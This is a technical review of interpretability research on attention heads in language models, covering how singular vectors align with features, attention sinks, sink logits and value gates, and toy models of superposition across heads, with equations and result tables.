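Features in language models are less evenly spread than the theory assumes. On a scale of unevenness where perfectly even features score 0, Franco and colleagues measured SAE features in GPT-2 Small at 10 to 55, depending on the layer. Their theorem for uneven features gives no guarantee when unevenness exceeds about 0.11. When they froze the toy features and stretched them to similar levels of unevenness, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. However, the features the head used were orthogonal before the stretching, which made alignment easier.

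### A test in GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If each singular vector pair detects one feature pair, a score that depends on only a few feature pairs should come from only a few terms of

$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_k (x_i^\top \phi_k)\, \sigma_k\, (\psi_k^\top x_j).$$

The researchers first subtracted the average score of the other positions, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. In the toy model, an input with one relevant feature pair produced one large term, while inputs with no relevant pair did not show this pattern. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) had used related methods to trace information between heads.

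The language-model test used sentences in which one of two people gives something away and the model has to name the recipient. Earlier researchers had identified the heads involved. For one such prompt, Franco and colleagues followed 12 heads through the training of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The scores depended on fewer terms as training went on, and one to four terms were typically enough to account for the attention to the expected position. In the trained GPT-2, a small number of terms was also enough for most of the heads studied, across 128 prompts.

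Counting terms this way can overstate how concentrated a score is, because the terms can be positive or negative, and a few large positive ones may add up to the total while many others cancel out. A separate measure of concentration gives firmer support. It showed the same trend in Pythia, and the trend disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors without changing the singular values. The pattern therefore depends on the directions of the singular vectors and not just on a few large singular values. Some of the largest terms came from the smallest singular values.

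This evidence fits alignment but doesn't show that each direction is one of the model's features. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In one head, a pair of singular vectors linked words such as "pumpkin" with seasonal events such as Halloween. Setting the pair's singular value to zero weakened the attention between them. Another pair in the same head seemed to concern places.

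Many other vectors received an interpretation score of zero, and Cho and colleagues warn that a singular vector may not represent a single feature. They also note that automated methods can produce plausible descriptions of random directions, so the intervention on the Halloween pair is stronger evidence than the descriptions. They looked only at the top three vectors, so they may have missed important directions with small singular values.

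### When features mix and when they separate

The two toy models differ in several ways that affect the outcome:

| | Fixed features | Trained features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | Random and fixed | Learned with the head |
| Penalty for overlap in the stream | None | Reconstruction error |
| Stream width | 32 | 10 in most runs |
| Head width | 8 or 16 | 4 to 10 in most runs |
| Positions to choose from | 16 | 4 in most runs |
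| Importance of the matches | Equal | Usually ranked |

A head's width relative to the number of matches determines whether it has to mix them. Lee and colleagues' heads also kept components separate when they had enough dimensions. Franco and colleagues' main runs had no more pairs than head dimensions, so the heads did not have to mix them.

In additional runs, Franco and colleagues gave a 5-wide head five to ten pairs. Most singular vectors still matched one pair each, but the pairs with the lowest target scores shared the weakest singular vector, so the head could confuse features from different pairs. The same happened in 10-wide heads with up to 20 pairs. Both designs therefore produce overlap when the head has too few dimensions. The ranking of the pairs may explain why training kept some of them separate in Franco and colleagues' design, since Lee and colleagues' components were all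 equally useful. Neither group tested this by changing only the ranking.

The reconstruction penalty affects a different kind of overlap, between the features that a head uses and everything else in the stream. It can reduce this overlap only if the feature directions can move. It does not give the head more dimensions, so the 5-wide heads had to share channels even with the penalty. Singular vectors also aligned in the experiment with frozen features, so alignment does not require the penalty.

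A language model has no separate reconstruction loss. Training may still discourage overlap between features that later layers need, but how strongly is unknown. Both toy models also draw their hidden variables or features independently. By contrast, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* uses autoencoders that compress records of the words in internet text, and in these autoencoders related words form clusters. A head that reads one member of such a cluster may not benefit from separating it from the others.

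In a language model, many heads share one stream, which is the biggest difference from a toy model with one head. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 768 stream dimensions, so each head could have only about five dimensions to itself. Heads need fewer dimensions in total if they read the same directions, and Franco and colleagues cite evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads. Heads can also divide the relations among themselves, which *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* identifies as a way to reduce interference. A toy model with one head cannot show how training would balance these options.

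## Filtering interference out of copied values

Keeping features apart in the queries and keys helps a head find the right position, but the head then copies whatever that position's value contains. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Richard Zhe Wang argues that a softmax attention head must always attend to something and can't remove unwanted content from a value it reads. Wang trained language models with a separate remedy for each limitation to measure how much each remedy helps.

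### Both limits from the equations

Split each value into wanted content $c_j$ and interference $n_j$. The head's output before the matrix $W_O$ is then

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, c_j + \sum_j A_{ij}\, n_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1.$$

Because the weights sum to one, the output is a weighted average of the values. It can be close to zero only if the values with most of the weight are close to zero or cancel. A head with no match therefore still copies something. The weight $A_{ij}$ also scales $c_j$ and $n_j$ equally, so attention alone can't filter one from the other.

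Wang calls the two missing abilities abstention and noise filtering. Abstention depends on the query, because the head should write nothing to the residual stream when nothing in the context matches. Some content should stay out of the stream whatever the query is, so noise filtering depends on the value instead.

### Attention sinks as a makeshift

Ordinary models get round the first limit with attention sinks, a term from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Training makes the value at the sink small, so the unneeded attention adds little to the output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how small it has to be. If the sink $s$ receives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, no value is longer than $V$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$, then

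$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

For example, suppose the sink gets 95 per cent of the attention and the longest value has length 1. If the output's length must stay below 0.05, the sink's value can have a length of at most about 0.11.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the tokens so far when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model that does this accurately must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. If it attended to ordinary tokens there, their values would have to be almost zero, and the model could not output their average at the trigger. For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer at some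 position. Attention with a ReLU in place of the softmax can solve the task without a sink, because its weights don't have to sum to one.

Heads in language models switch on and off in a similar way. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2 7B is active on code, but on Wikipedia text it attends to the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) gives further evidence that normalisation is responsible for attention sinks. Models with unnormalised sigmoid attention had no sinks and a similar loss, and sinks returned when the weights had to sum to one.

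Training can reinforce a sink once it begins to form. *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (Bu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradient reaching a value is proportional to the attention on it. When a head needs to output nothing, the sink's value therefore gets the strongest push towards zero. As that value shrinks, the head can put unneeded attention on the sink with less effect on its output.

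A sink also needs room in the query-key space. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that, in experiments based on a 7-billion-parameter model, a measure of how common sinks are rose from 4 per cent with heads 8 dimensions wide to 46 per cent with heads 128 dimensions wide. The proposed explanation is that a wider head can separate the sink's key from all the others. If so, a very narrow head has both more overlap between features and less room for a sink.

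Sinks may do more than let a head do nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep a model from mixing too much information across positions. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found some sinks with tiny value vectors, and setting these to zero had little effect on the final representations. Other sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, and zeroing those changed the representations substantially. Heavy attention to one token therefore does not by itself show that a head is inactive.

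### A learned sink in gpt-oss

A more direct remedy adds a learned number $b_h$, the sink logit, to each head's softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}.$$

The extra term acts like an additional token with score $b_h$ and a value of zero. Attention weight on it adds nothing to the output, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. OpenAI gave every head in its gpt-oss models such a term so that a head could attend to none of the tokens.

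Wang measured how gpt-oss-20b uses the phantom. The twelve layers that attend only to a window of nearby tokens put 48 per cent of their attention on the phantom and almost none on the first token. The twelve layers that attend to the whole context put 34 per cent on the phantom, but six of them put 9 to 17 per cent of the remaining attention on the first token. The first token's value vector in those six layers was at least as long as a typical one, so these heads were not using the token to output nothing.

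Wang concludes that they read the first token as content. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also found first-token sinks in gpt-oss but suggests another explanation. Because the phantom has no value vector, a head may still use the first token to add a constant vector. The long values fit both explanations, but a constant contribution is more likely because the first token can attend only to itself, so its value contains nothing about the rest of the text.

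### Gates on values

A gate is a multiplier, usually between 0 and 1, that the network computes from its own activations. Wang studied gates that scale each value by a number $g_j$ computed from that value alone. A short lemma shows what such a gate does. Let $Z_i = \sum_l g_l A_{il}$ be the average gate value, weighted by attention, and let $\tilde A_{ij} = g_j A_{ij} / Z_i$. The gated head's output is then

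$$r_i = Z_i \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The new weights $\tilde A_{ij}$ again sum to one, so the gate moves attention towards the values it lets through and then shrinks the whole output by multiplying it by $Z_i$. If a head attends equally to two positions with gates of 0.9 and 0.1, its output is half of what it would be with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and without a gate.

The shrinking seems to matter more than the shift in attention. When Wang trained models with the new weights but without the factor $Z_i$, the gates stayed almost fully open. The loss hardly changed at 10 and 124 million parameters. At 50 million it fell by 0.0017, which is several times the standard error but only a quarter of the reduction when the same gate scaled the values.

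Wang tested two gates:

$$g_j^{norm} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(8\left(\frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} - \tau_h\right)\right), \qquad g_j^{proj} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(w_h^\top v_j + c_h\big).$$

The sigmoid maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The norm gate closes on values shorter than a learned threshold $\tau_h$. The projection gate, from Bu and colleagues, opens or closes depending on the value's component along a learned direction $w_h$. Both gates start almost fully open.

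Each gate multiplies a whole value vector by one number, so it cannot separate two features within the same value. It can remove interference only by suppressing values that consist mostly of unwanted content.

### A task that only filtering can solve

Wang built a synthetic task that isolates the value path. A single head reads 64 items, each a 64-dimensional feature vector. The vectors come from a set of 64, 128, 256 or 512 features, which is one to eight per dimension. They are orthogonal when there is one feature per dimension and overlap at random when there are more. Sixteen of the features are relevant, and each item is a relevant feature with probability 0.15. The task is to determine from a linear readout of the head's output which relevant features occurred.

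Because the keys are only random tags, the head can't pick out the relevant items. If it attends to all items equally, about 54 irrelevant items enter the average. With the typical overlap of 0.125, they disturb the reading of one relevant item by about 0.9 times its strength. A trained readout can correct for some of this interference when there are few features, but it can correct for less as their number grows.

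The ordinary head's error rose rapidly with the number of features per dimension. Adding a phantom position did not help, because the head could not detect when to use it. The norm gate came close to an oracle, a model trained and tested with every irrelevant value set to zero. It could do this if the value matrix kept only the 16 dimensions spanned by the relevant features. Relevant items would then keep their full length, while a random irrelevant item would keep about half its length, so a length threshold could separate them.

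In another version of the task, the items themselves served as keys. The head put almost all its attention on relevant items, and the gate no longer had any advantage. Filtering therefore helps only with irrelevant items that attention fails to exclude. The task is also easier than filtering in a language model, because each item holds a single feature and the gate can discard an irrelevant value entirely.

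### How much each remedy helps in language models

Wang then trained models with 10, 50, 124 and 350 million parameters on educational web text, using three random seeds for most variants. Models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order, so they could be compared seed by seed. The table shows the reductions in loss and their standard errors in thousandths of a nat (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

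| Change | 10M | 50M | 124M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink logit | 18.5 ± 3.3 | 6.8 ± 0.3 | 5.2 ± 2.5 | 10.3 ± 8.4 |
| Norm gate | 3.7 ± 2.6 | 6.9 ± 0.8 | 5.9 ± 1.2 | – |
| Projection gate | 11.3 ± 2.9 | 9.4 ± 1.1 | 9.1 ± 1.1 | – |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 22.1 ± 2.9 | 13.3 ± 1.8 | 10.6 ± 2.2 | 19.3 ± 5.7 |
| Norm gate, added to sink logit | −0.8 ± 1.3 | 3.0 ± 0.9 | 3.6 ± 0.6 | 8.4 ± 3.9 |
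| Projection gate, added to sink logit | 3.6 ± 0.8 | 6.5 ± 1.6 | 5.4 ± 1.2 | 8.9 ± 2.7 |

The last two rows measure the effect of filtering, because those models could already abstain. At 10 million parameters, most of the combined benefit came from abstention. At 124 million, adding the projection gate accounted for 51 per cent of it. All the gains are small. The largest at 350 million parameters lowers perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 2 per cent.

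The sink logit's benefit fell between 10 and 124 million parameters. This is the best-supported trend, at about three times its standard error. The norm gate's contribution to filtering clearly grew over the same range. The projection gate's rise from 3.6 to 8.9 is less certain, at less than twice its standard error. The larger models were also trained on more text, and all but the smallest had longer contexts, so model size may not be the only cause.

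At 350 million parameters, the error on the sink logit's benefit is almost as large as the benefit, which was 1.3, 27.1 and 2.6 in the three seeds' runs. Wang concludes from the average that filtering contributes as much as abstention at this size, but the contributions weren't equal in any of the runs. In two of them, adding the projection gate gained more than four times as much as the sink logit had, while in the other the sink logit gained eight times as much as the gate.

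Wang suggests that the sink logit helps larger models less because they are better at imitating it. In models without a sink logit, attention to the first token rose from 6 per cent at 124 million parameters to 11 per cent at 350 million, and the relative length of that token's value vector fell from 0.42 to 0.36. With a sink logit, the first token received less than 1 per cent of attention and its value vector had normal length. The sink logit's share of all attention grew from 12 per cent in the smallest models to more than half in the largest, although the reduction in loss did not grow steadily.

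The two remedies are partly interchangeable. At the three smaller sizes, the sum of their separate gains was 22 to 35 per cent larger than the gain from using both together, though Wang calls this overlap small.

It is also unclear how much of the filtering removes interference from superposition. The gates did treat values attended to by the same query differently from one another, as a filter should. But token identity explained 77 to 81 per cent of the variation in gate values. The gates most strongly suppressed punctuation, line breaks and words such as "the". A model could benefit from ignoring these tokens even if none of its features overlapped.

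### Adding interference on purpose

To test filtering more directly, Wang added noise to the shortest quarter of the values in each head of the trained models. The noise was a vector taken from a value that the same head had computed elsewhere, almost always in an unrelated text. Its strength is its length relative to the median length of the head's values. The table gives the resulting increase in loss, in nats, at 124 million parameters.

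| Model | Attention on corrupted values | Strength 0.4 | Strength 0.8 | Strength 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Sink logit | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| Norm gate | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 | 6.82 |
| Projection gate | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 | 1.89 |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 19% | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.77 |

The sink logit can't remove noise from a value, so it protected the model by reducing attention to the corrupted values. The model with the norm gate attended to them more than the ordinary model, yet its loss rose less when the noise was weak, so the gate must have removed some of the noise. Stronger noise made the values long enough to pass the gate's threshold, and the norm gate then did worse than no gate. The projection gate failed when the noise pointed along the gate's learned direction. With half the values corrupted at strength 0.4, such noise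 raised the loss by 0.56, compared with 0.05 for noise in a random fixed direction.

This test probably favours the models with remedies. The shortest values include those at the ordinary model's attention sinks, and a sink works only while its value stays small. Some of that model's extra loss may therefore come from disrupting its sinks rather than from a lack of filtering. Wang also tested only one model of each kind.

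Five ungated Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters were also vulnerable. Content from another text did roughly one and a half to three times as much damage as Gaussian noise of the same length, except at the highest strength. The evidence from these models and gpt-oss-20b concerns damage and sinks, and Wang did not measure the benefit of filtering in any model above 350 million parameters.

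### Rival explanations of why gates help

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates at a much larger scale and explained their benefit differently. Their main models had 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion were active for each token. Most of their gates depend on the token at the query's position and scale a head's output after the head has averaged the values. Such a gate can suppress a head's output for a particular query, but it can't scale values from different positions by different amounts.

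| Change to attention | Perplexity | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Output gate, one multiplier per entry | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Output gate, one multiplier per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Value gate, one multiplier per entry | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Each head's output rescaled to a standard size | 5.847 | not reported |
| Output gate restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |
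| Output gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 36.4% |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to nonlinearity and sparsity. The OV circuit is a low-rank linear map, and a nonlinear step between its two matrices lets the head compute more functions. Sparsity means that most gate values are close to zero, so the gate blocks much of the output. The restricted gate, which is nonlinear but can never close, gave about half the gain of the best gate. This supports the view that closing the gate helps in a way that nonlinearity alone does not.

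Removing sinks does not explain the improvement. The value gate produced more than three quarters of the best gain while leaving 30 per cent of attention on the first token. Conversely, in the 7-billion-parameter experiments of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, gates computed from the current representation nearly eliminated sinks but left perplexity almost unchanged, at 10.0 or 10.1 compared with 10.1 without gates. Gates that did not depend on the input left most of the sinks in place. Sinks thus seem to be a fairly good substitute for a gate that responds to the query.

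In vision transformers, gates can remove one kind of attention sink but create another. Fesser and colleagues found that gating reduced the number of do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but increased the number of sinks that send a shared vector to all positions from 0.09 to 3.80.

Attention heads benefit from being able to do nothing, even without filtering. In Wang's smallest models, a phantom with a fixed score of zero lowered the loss by 0.0160, almost as much as the learned sink logit. The phantom adds no nonlinearity to the value path and can't filter, so its gain must come from letting heads do nothing. An extra sink token with a learned value lowered the loss by only 0.0025 ± 0.0041, which suggests that the unneeded attention has to contribute nothing to the output.

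Bu and colleagues found that their value gate lowered the perplexity of OPT-125m, a small language model, from 15.95 to 15.49, while a learnable sink lowered it only to 15.92. Wang interprets the difference as filtering. However, neither made a difference in BERT, an older model that predicts masked words.

Abstention and filtering may not account for all of the gain from added nonlinearity. Wang classes such nonlinearity as a kind of noise filter, but Qiu and colleagues got about two thirds of their best gain from a nonlinear step that rescales each head's output to a standard size. This rescaling prevents a head from producing a very small output, so it can't provide abstention. It also acts after the values are averaged, so it can't suppress some of them and pass others.

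Using one multiplier per entry instead of one per head added little, although per-entry gates could in principle separate features within a value by suppressing some dimensions and passing others. A single multiplier per head gave 88 per cent of the best output gate's gain, and for value gates it did slightly better than one multiplier per entry.

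## Toy models of features spread across heads

Sinks and gates change what one head writes. An attention operation may also depend on several heads at once, in which case no single head explains it. Researchers began to study this possibility in toy models in 2023, and some later changed their minds about whether to call it superposition.

### What attention superposition means

Attention superposition is superposition across attention heads instead of dimensions. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed it at Anthropic in May 2023, describing an attention feature as a relationship between a pair of tokens that corresponds to a linear combination of the heads attending between them. In a layer with $H$ heads, feature $a$ has a vector $m_a$ of $H$ head loadings, which give each head's share in the feature. A feature with a head to itself has only one nonzero loading. If there are more features than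 heads, at least some of these vectors must overlap.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) predicts from the superposition hypothesis that an attention feature should involve several heads and that a head should take part in several features. Both predictions could also hold for heads that simply cooperate on a task, so confirming them doesn't establish superposition. The question is hard to settle in language models because nobody knows their underlying features, as *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out. In a toy model the experimenter chooses the features, but the first toy model of attention superposition showed that this choice can also mislead.

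### Skip-trigrams that share a token

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. Two such skip-trigrams might be 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5, meaning that if a 0 occurred earlier, 4 follows a 1 and 5 follows a 2.

One head can't implement both rules by attending to the 0, because it would promote 4 and 5 equally whether the current token was 1 or 2, as in the "keep … in bay" error. Anthropic calls such trigrams OV-incoherent.

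When there were more of these trigrams than heads, the models spread them across heads. In the published example, each trigram depended on at least two heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan concluded that the heads held the trigrams in superposition and warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading. They did not yet understand the algorithm, and with many trigrams their diagrams of the heads became too complex to read.

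In *Gated Attention Blocks*, Chris Mathwin and colleagues illustrate one way in which two heads could store three such trigrams. Each of two trigrams uses one head, and the third uses both. For example, suppose the heads add the following amounts to the logits of three possible next tokens, P, Q and R. (Logits are the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities.)

| Heads attending to the shared token | P | Q | R |
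|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Head B | −2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both heads | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The present token determines which heads attend to the shared token, and each combination of heads gives a different token the highest logit. Four heads have 15 such combinations, so in principle they could store 15 trigrams. Mathwin and colleagues set weights by hand to implement this scheme, but the models they trained did not seem to follow it exactly.

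### One head predicts and the other cancels

Two months after the first note, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah presented a different algorithm in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). They showed that two heads are enough to model a large number of these trigrams with zero loss.

Head 0 always attends to the present token and predicts as if a 0 had occurred earlier. It promotes 4 when the present token is 1, and 5 when it is 2. Head 1 attends to the 0 if there is one, and writes nothing. If there is no 0, head 1 attends to the present token and writes the exact opposite of head 0's output. With logits of size 10, the two rules work as follows:

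| Context | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +10 for 4 | nothing | +10 for 4 |
| 0 … 2 | +10 for 5 | nothing | +10 for 5 |
| 7 … 1 | +10 for 4 | −10 for 4 | 0 |
| 7 … 2 | +10 for 5 | −10 for 5 | 0 |

Where the sum is zero, all tokens are equally likely, which is correct for random text.

The softmax makes head 1's behaviour depend on whether the context contains a 0. Suppose a 0 gets an attention score of 20, the current token gets a score of 10 and every other token gets a score of 0. If the context contains a 0, it receives more than 99.99 per cent of the attention. If the context has no 0 and ten other tokens, the current token receives more than 99.9 per cent. A list of skip-trigrams leaves out this competition between positions, so it can't express "do this unless a 0 is present".

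Adding a third rule, 0 … 3 → 6, requires only new entries in the two OV circuits, one promoting 6 and one cancelling it. Two heads are still enough, provided they are wide enough to tell the present tokens apart, because the layer performs only two operations, prediction and conditional cancellation. If the model could learn its embeddings, one head might be enough, because the direct path from the present token to the output could make the prediction, but the toy model's trivial embeddings prevent this.

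Trained models divided the work less neatly, with each head handling a subset of the trigrams. For example, head 0 could predict after a 1 and cancel after a 2, while head 1 did the reverse. Each head would then seem to do two unrelated jobs, although the algorithm would be the same.

Conerly, Jermyn and Olah wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that attention head superposition is the best description of the example, at least if features are directions in activation space. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) similarly suggests that heads in language models that promote a name and heads that suppress it may be parts of one unit.

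### Five attention features in two heads

In Anthropic's January 2024 update, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly describe a toy model that looks much more like ordinary superposition. It starts with five heads, each standing for one attention feature. Head $a$ has a fixed, random OV matrix $W^{(a)}$ with few nonzero entries. For each training example, the experimenters generate random stream vectors and a random sparse attention pattern $A^{(a)}$ for each head. The target is the output of the five heads, passed through a ReLU.

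The trained model has to reproduce this target with only two heads. It receives the five attention patterns and learns a $2 \times 5$ matrix of loadings $m_{ha}$ that mixes them into two. The same matrix mixes the OV circuits:

$$\tilde A^{(h)} = \sum_a m_{ha} A^{(a)}, \qquad \tilde W^{(h)} = \sum_a m_{ha} W^{(a)}.$$

Multiplying out the two heads' output at position $i$, before the ReLU, shows where interference enters:

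$$\sum_h \sum_j \tilde A^{(h)}_{ij}\, \tilde W^{(h)} x_j = \sum_a \sum_b (m_a^\top m_b) \sum_j A^{(a)}_{ij}\, W^{(b)} x_j.$$

The terms with $a = b$ are wanted. In the unwanted terms, where $a \neq b$, information from the position that feature $a$ attends to passes through the OV circuit of feature $b$. The size of each unwanted term depends on the overlap $m_a^\top m_b$ between the two features' loadings. Five vectors in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so some unwanted terms must remain if the model keeps all five features.

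The overlaps play the same role as the entries of $W^\top W$ in *Toy Models of Superposition*. This helps explain the main result, that the five loading vectors, plotted as points in a plane, formed a geometry that strongly resembled the one in that paper.

Superposition tended to appear only when the OV circuits were sparse. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly do not explain this, but the ReLU is a likely reason. For random OV matrices of the same overall size, sparsity doesn't reduce the average squared size of the interference, but it makes the interference more likely to land on output entries where the target is zero. There, the ReLU removes any negative interference. With dense OV circuits, interference falls on the same entries as the signal, and the ReLU can't separate them.

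The main limitation is that the model's attention patterns are fixed in advance, whereas a real head computes its pattern from queries and keys. If two features share a head's query-key space, their scores add, so the exponentials of those scores multiply. The resulting pattern is generally not a weighted sum of the patterns each feature would produce alone. Real attention weights also can't be negative, so with two heads, the loadings that mix the patterns would have to lie in one quadrant of the plane, which leaves much less room for five features.

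The experiment thus shows that compressing attention features can be beneficial if heads can produce the mixed patterns, but it does not show that heads can produce them. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues apply multitoken transcoders to language models. These transcoders mix attention patterns in the same way.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies softmax heads that compute their own attention patterns. The model has to solve several regression problems from examples in its context. With enough heads, each problem gets its own pair of heads, one with positive query-key weights and one with negative. When a model with three heads had to solve two problems, one head was positive, another was negative, and the third was negative for the first problem and positive for the second. The paper calls this superposition because the third head works on both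 problems. The model still had more heads than problems, but fewer than the four needed for two separate pairs.

### When the answer depends on two earlier tokens

In the skip-trigram task, the output has to change with the present token while the attended token stays the same. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, by Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe, instead keeps the present token fixed at 0 and makes the right answer depend on two earlier tokens. Greenspan and Wynroe argue that such tasks also push a model to spread its computation over heads, because what a head should copy from one token depends on another token that the head isn't attending to.

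The input tokens are the numbers 0 to 11. In a sequence with a pattern to learn, the last token is 0 and exactly two earlier tokens are from 1 to 4. Each of the ten possible unordered pairs, counting repeats, has its own arbitrary answer. For example, 3 follows a context with 1 and 4, while 7 follows a context with two 3s. The other sequences consist of random tokens from 5 to 11.

A one-layer model with two heads of width 5 solved the task perfectly. Each head learned a strict ranking of the four tokens and put all its attention on the highest-ranked one present. Head 0's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1's was the reverse, so the heads attended to different tokens whenever the context contained two different ones.

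Each head then promotes the answers for pairs that include the attended token. It can leave some of them out. If head 0 attends to 3, there can't be a 2 in the context, because the head would have attended to the 2 instead. It therefore has no need to promote the answer for the pair 2 and 3. In an idealised version, the heads promote these pairs:

| Tokens in context | Head 0 attends to, and promotes | Head 1 attends to, and promotes | In both lists |
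|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3: {3,3}, {3,4}, {1,3} | 4: {4,4}, {3,4}, {2,4} | {3,4} |
| 1 and 2 | 2: {2,2}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {1,2} | 1: {1,1}, {1,4}, {1,3}, {1,2} | {1,2} |
| 3 and 3 | 3: {3,3}, {3,4}, {1,3} | 3: {3,3}, {2,3} | {3,3} |

The two lists share exactly one pair in each of the ten cases, so the correct answer is the only one that both heads promote. A head's output therefore carries some information about tokens it does not attend to.

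Greenspan and Wynroe sometimes saw heads split their attention between tokens, but only when the heads were less than 3 wide. Two heads reached perfect accuracy on the sequences with a pattern even at a width of 1. A single head could solve the task if it was at least 4 wide.

### Whether a distributed algorithm is superposition

Lawrence Chan (2024) argues in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* for a narrower use of the word "superposition". A neuron or head is polysemantic if it seems to do several unrelated jobs. Superposition is only one possible explanation for this, and it requires more feature directions than dimensions, so no rotation of the activations can give every feature its own axis. Chan writes that most of the argument applies to superposition both across and within heads.

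Chan's example of polysemanticity without superposition is a small network that multiplies two numbers, using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big].$$

The problem has only two dimensions, and $x+y$ and $x-y$ are orthogonal directions in that space. Units that compute parts of this formula still seem to represent two features each, because they respond to both $x$ and $y$.

In a comment on Greenspan and Wynroe's post, Chan made the same objection to their model and described a solution with one head. The head attends equally to all tokens from 1 to 4. Each token contributes 3 to the logit for the pair that repeats it and 2 to the logits for its pairs with the other three tokens. The head averages these contributions, and the correct pair always gets the highest logit. If the context contains 3 and 4, the logit is 2 for {3,4}, 1.5 for {3,3} and {4,4}, and at most 1 for any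 other pair. If it contains 3 twice, {3,3} gets 3 and the other pairs with a 3 get 2.

This solution needs only four dimensions in the OV circuit, one for each token. The ten pairs don't have to be ten separate features that compete for two heads. In the trained model, each head handled part of a task that one head could do. Chan compared this to representing half a feature instead of several.

The comment also covered Anthropic's skip-trigrams, whose solution Chan regards as a natural division of labour between two heads. Chan took this as a broader warning that when an algorithm doesn't line up with individual heads, the model may still be computing it exactly, and the researcher may not have understood it yet.

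One of the post's authors replied that they now largely agreed with this view, and that neither polysemantic heads, nor a distributed representation, nor interference was sufficient evidence of superposition. But they defended part of the result. At width 1, the single-head solution isn't available, and the two heads do depend on interference between their outputs. Even when the model was wide enough for the single-head solution, training it with two heads produced the opposite preference orders.

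The width-1 case does have a shortage of dimensions. The two heads together write along only two directions, and the model must use these to select one of ten answers, so the answers have to overlap in that plane. Greenspan and Wynroe call overlap within a head's width "bottleneck superposition" to distinguish it from sharing among heads. The overlap can do little harm here because only one answer is right at a time.

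### Gated attention blocks

If several heads share an operation, replacing them with a larger set of heads might separate it. Mathwin and colleagues tried this with gated attention blocks. They trained a new attention layer with twice as many heads to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, and added a penalty for several heads moving information between the same two positions.

Each new head $h$ has a gate for every pair of positions:

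$$g^{(h)}_{ij} = \mathrm{clamp}\Big(\big(w_h^\top x_i + b_h\big)\big(w_h'^{\top} x_j + b_h'\big),\; 0,\; 1\Big).$$

The clamp turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. The gate multiplies the ordinary attention weight after the softmax, so a closed gate stops the head from copying anything between those two positions. The training loss is

$$L = L_{recon} + \alpha \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_h \big(g^{(h)}_{ij}\big)^{0.6} \Big)^{1/0.6},$$

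where $L_{recon}$ is the squared difference between the outputs of the new and old layers.

The exponent 0.6 penalizes sharing. For one pair of positions, the penalty is 1 for a single fully open gate and 1.59 for two half-open gates. Mathwin and colleagues kept the value and output weights at a fixed size so that the model could not shrink all the gates and enlarge its other weights to compensate.

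Mathwin and colleagues tested the method on trigrams that share a source token. They counted a head as sufficient for a trigram if the correct token kept the highest logit after they removed any combination of the other heads. In one trained model with four heads and five trigrams, four of the trigrams each had a sufficient head. The fifth, 0 … 4 → 9, depended on all four heads. In the new layer, which had eight heads, every trigram had a sufficient head. The method also worked on two smaller trained models and on models with weights set by hand.

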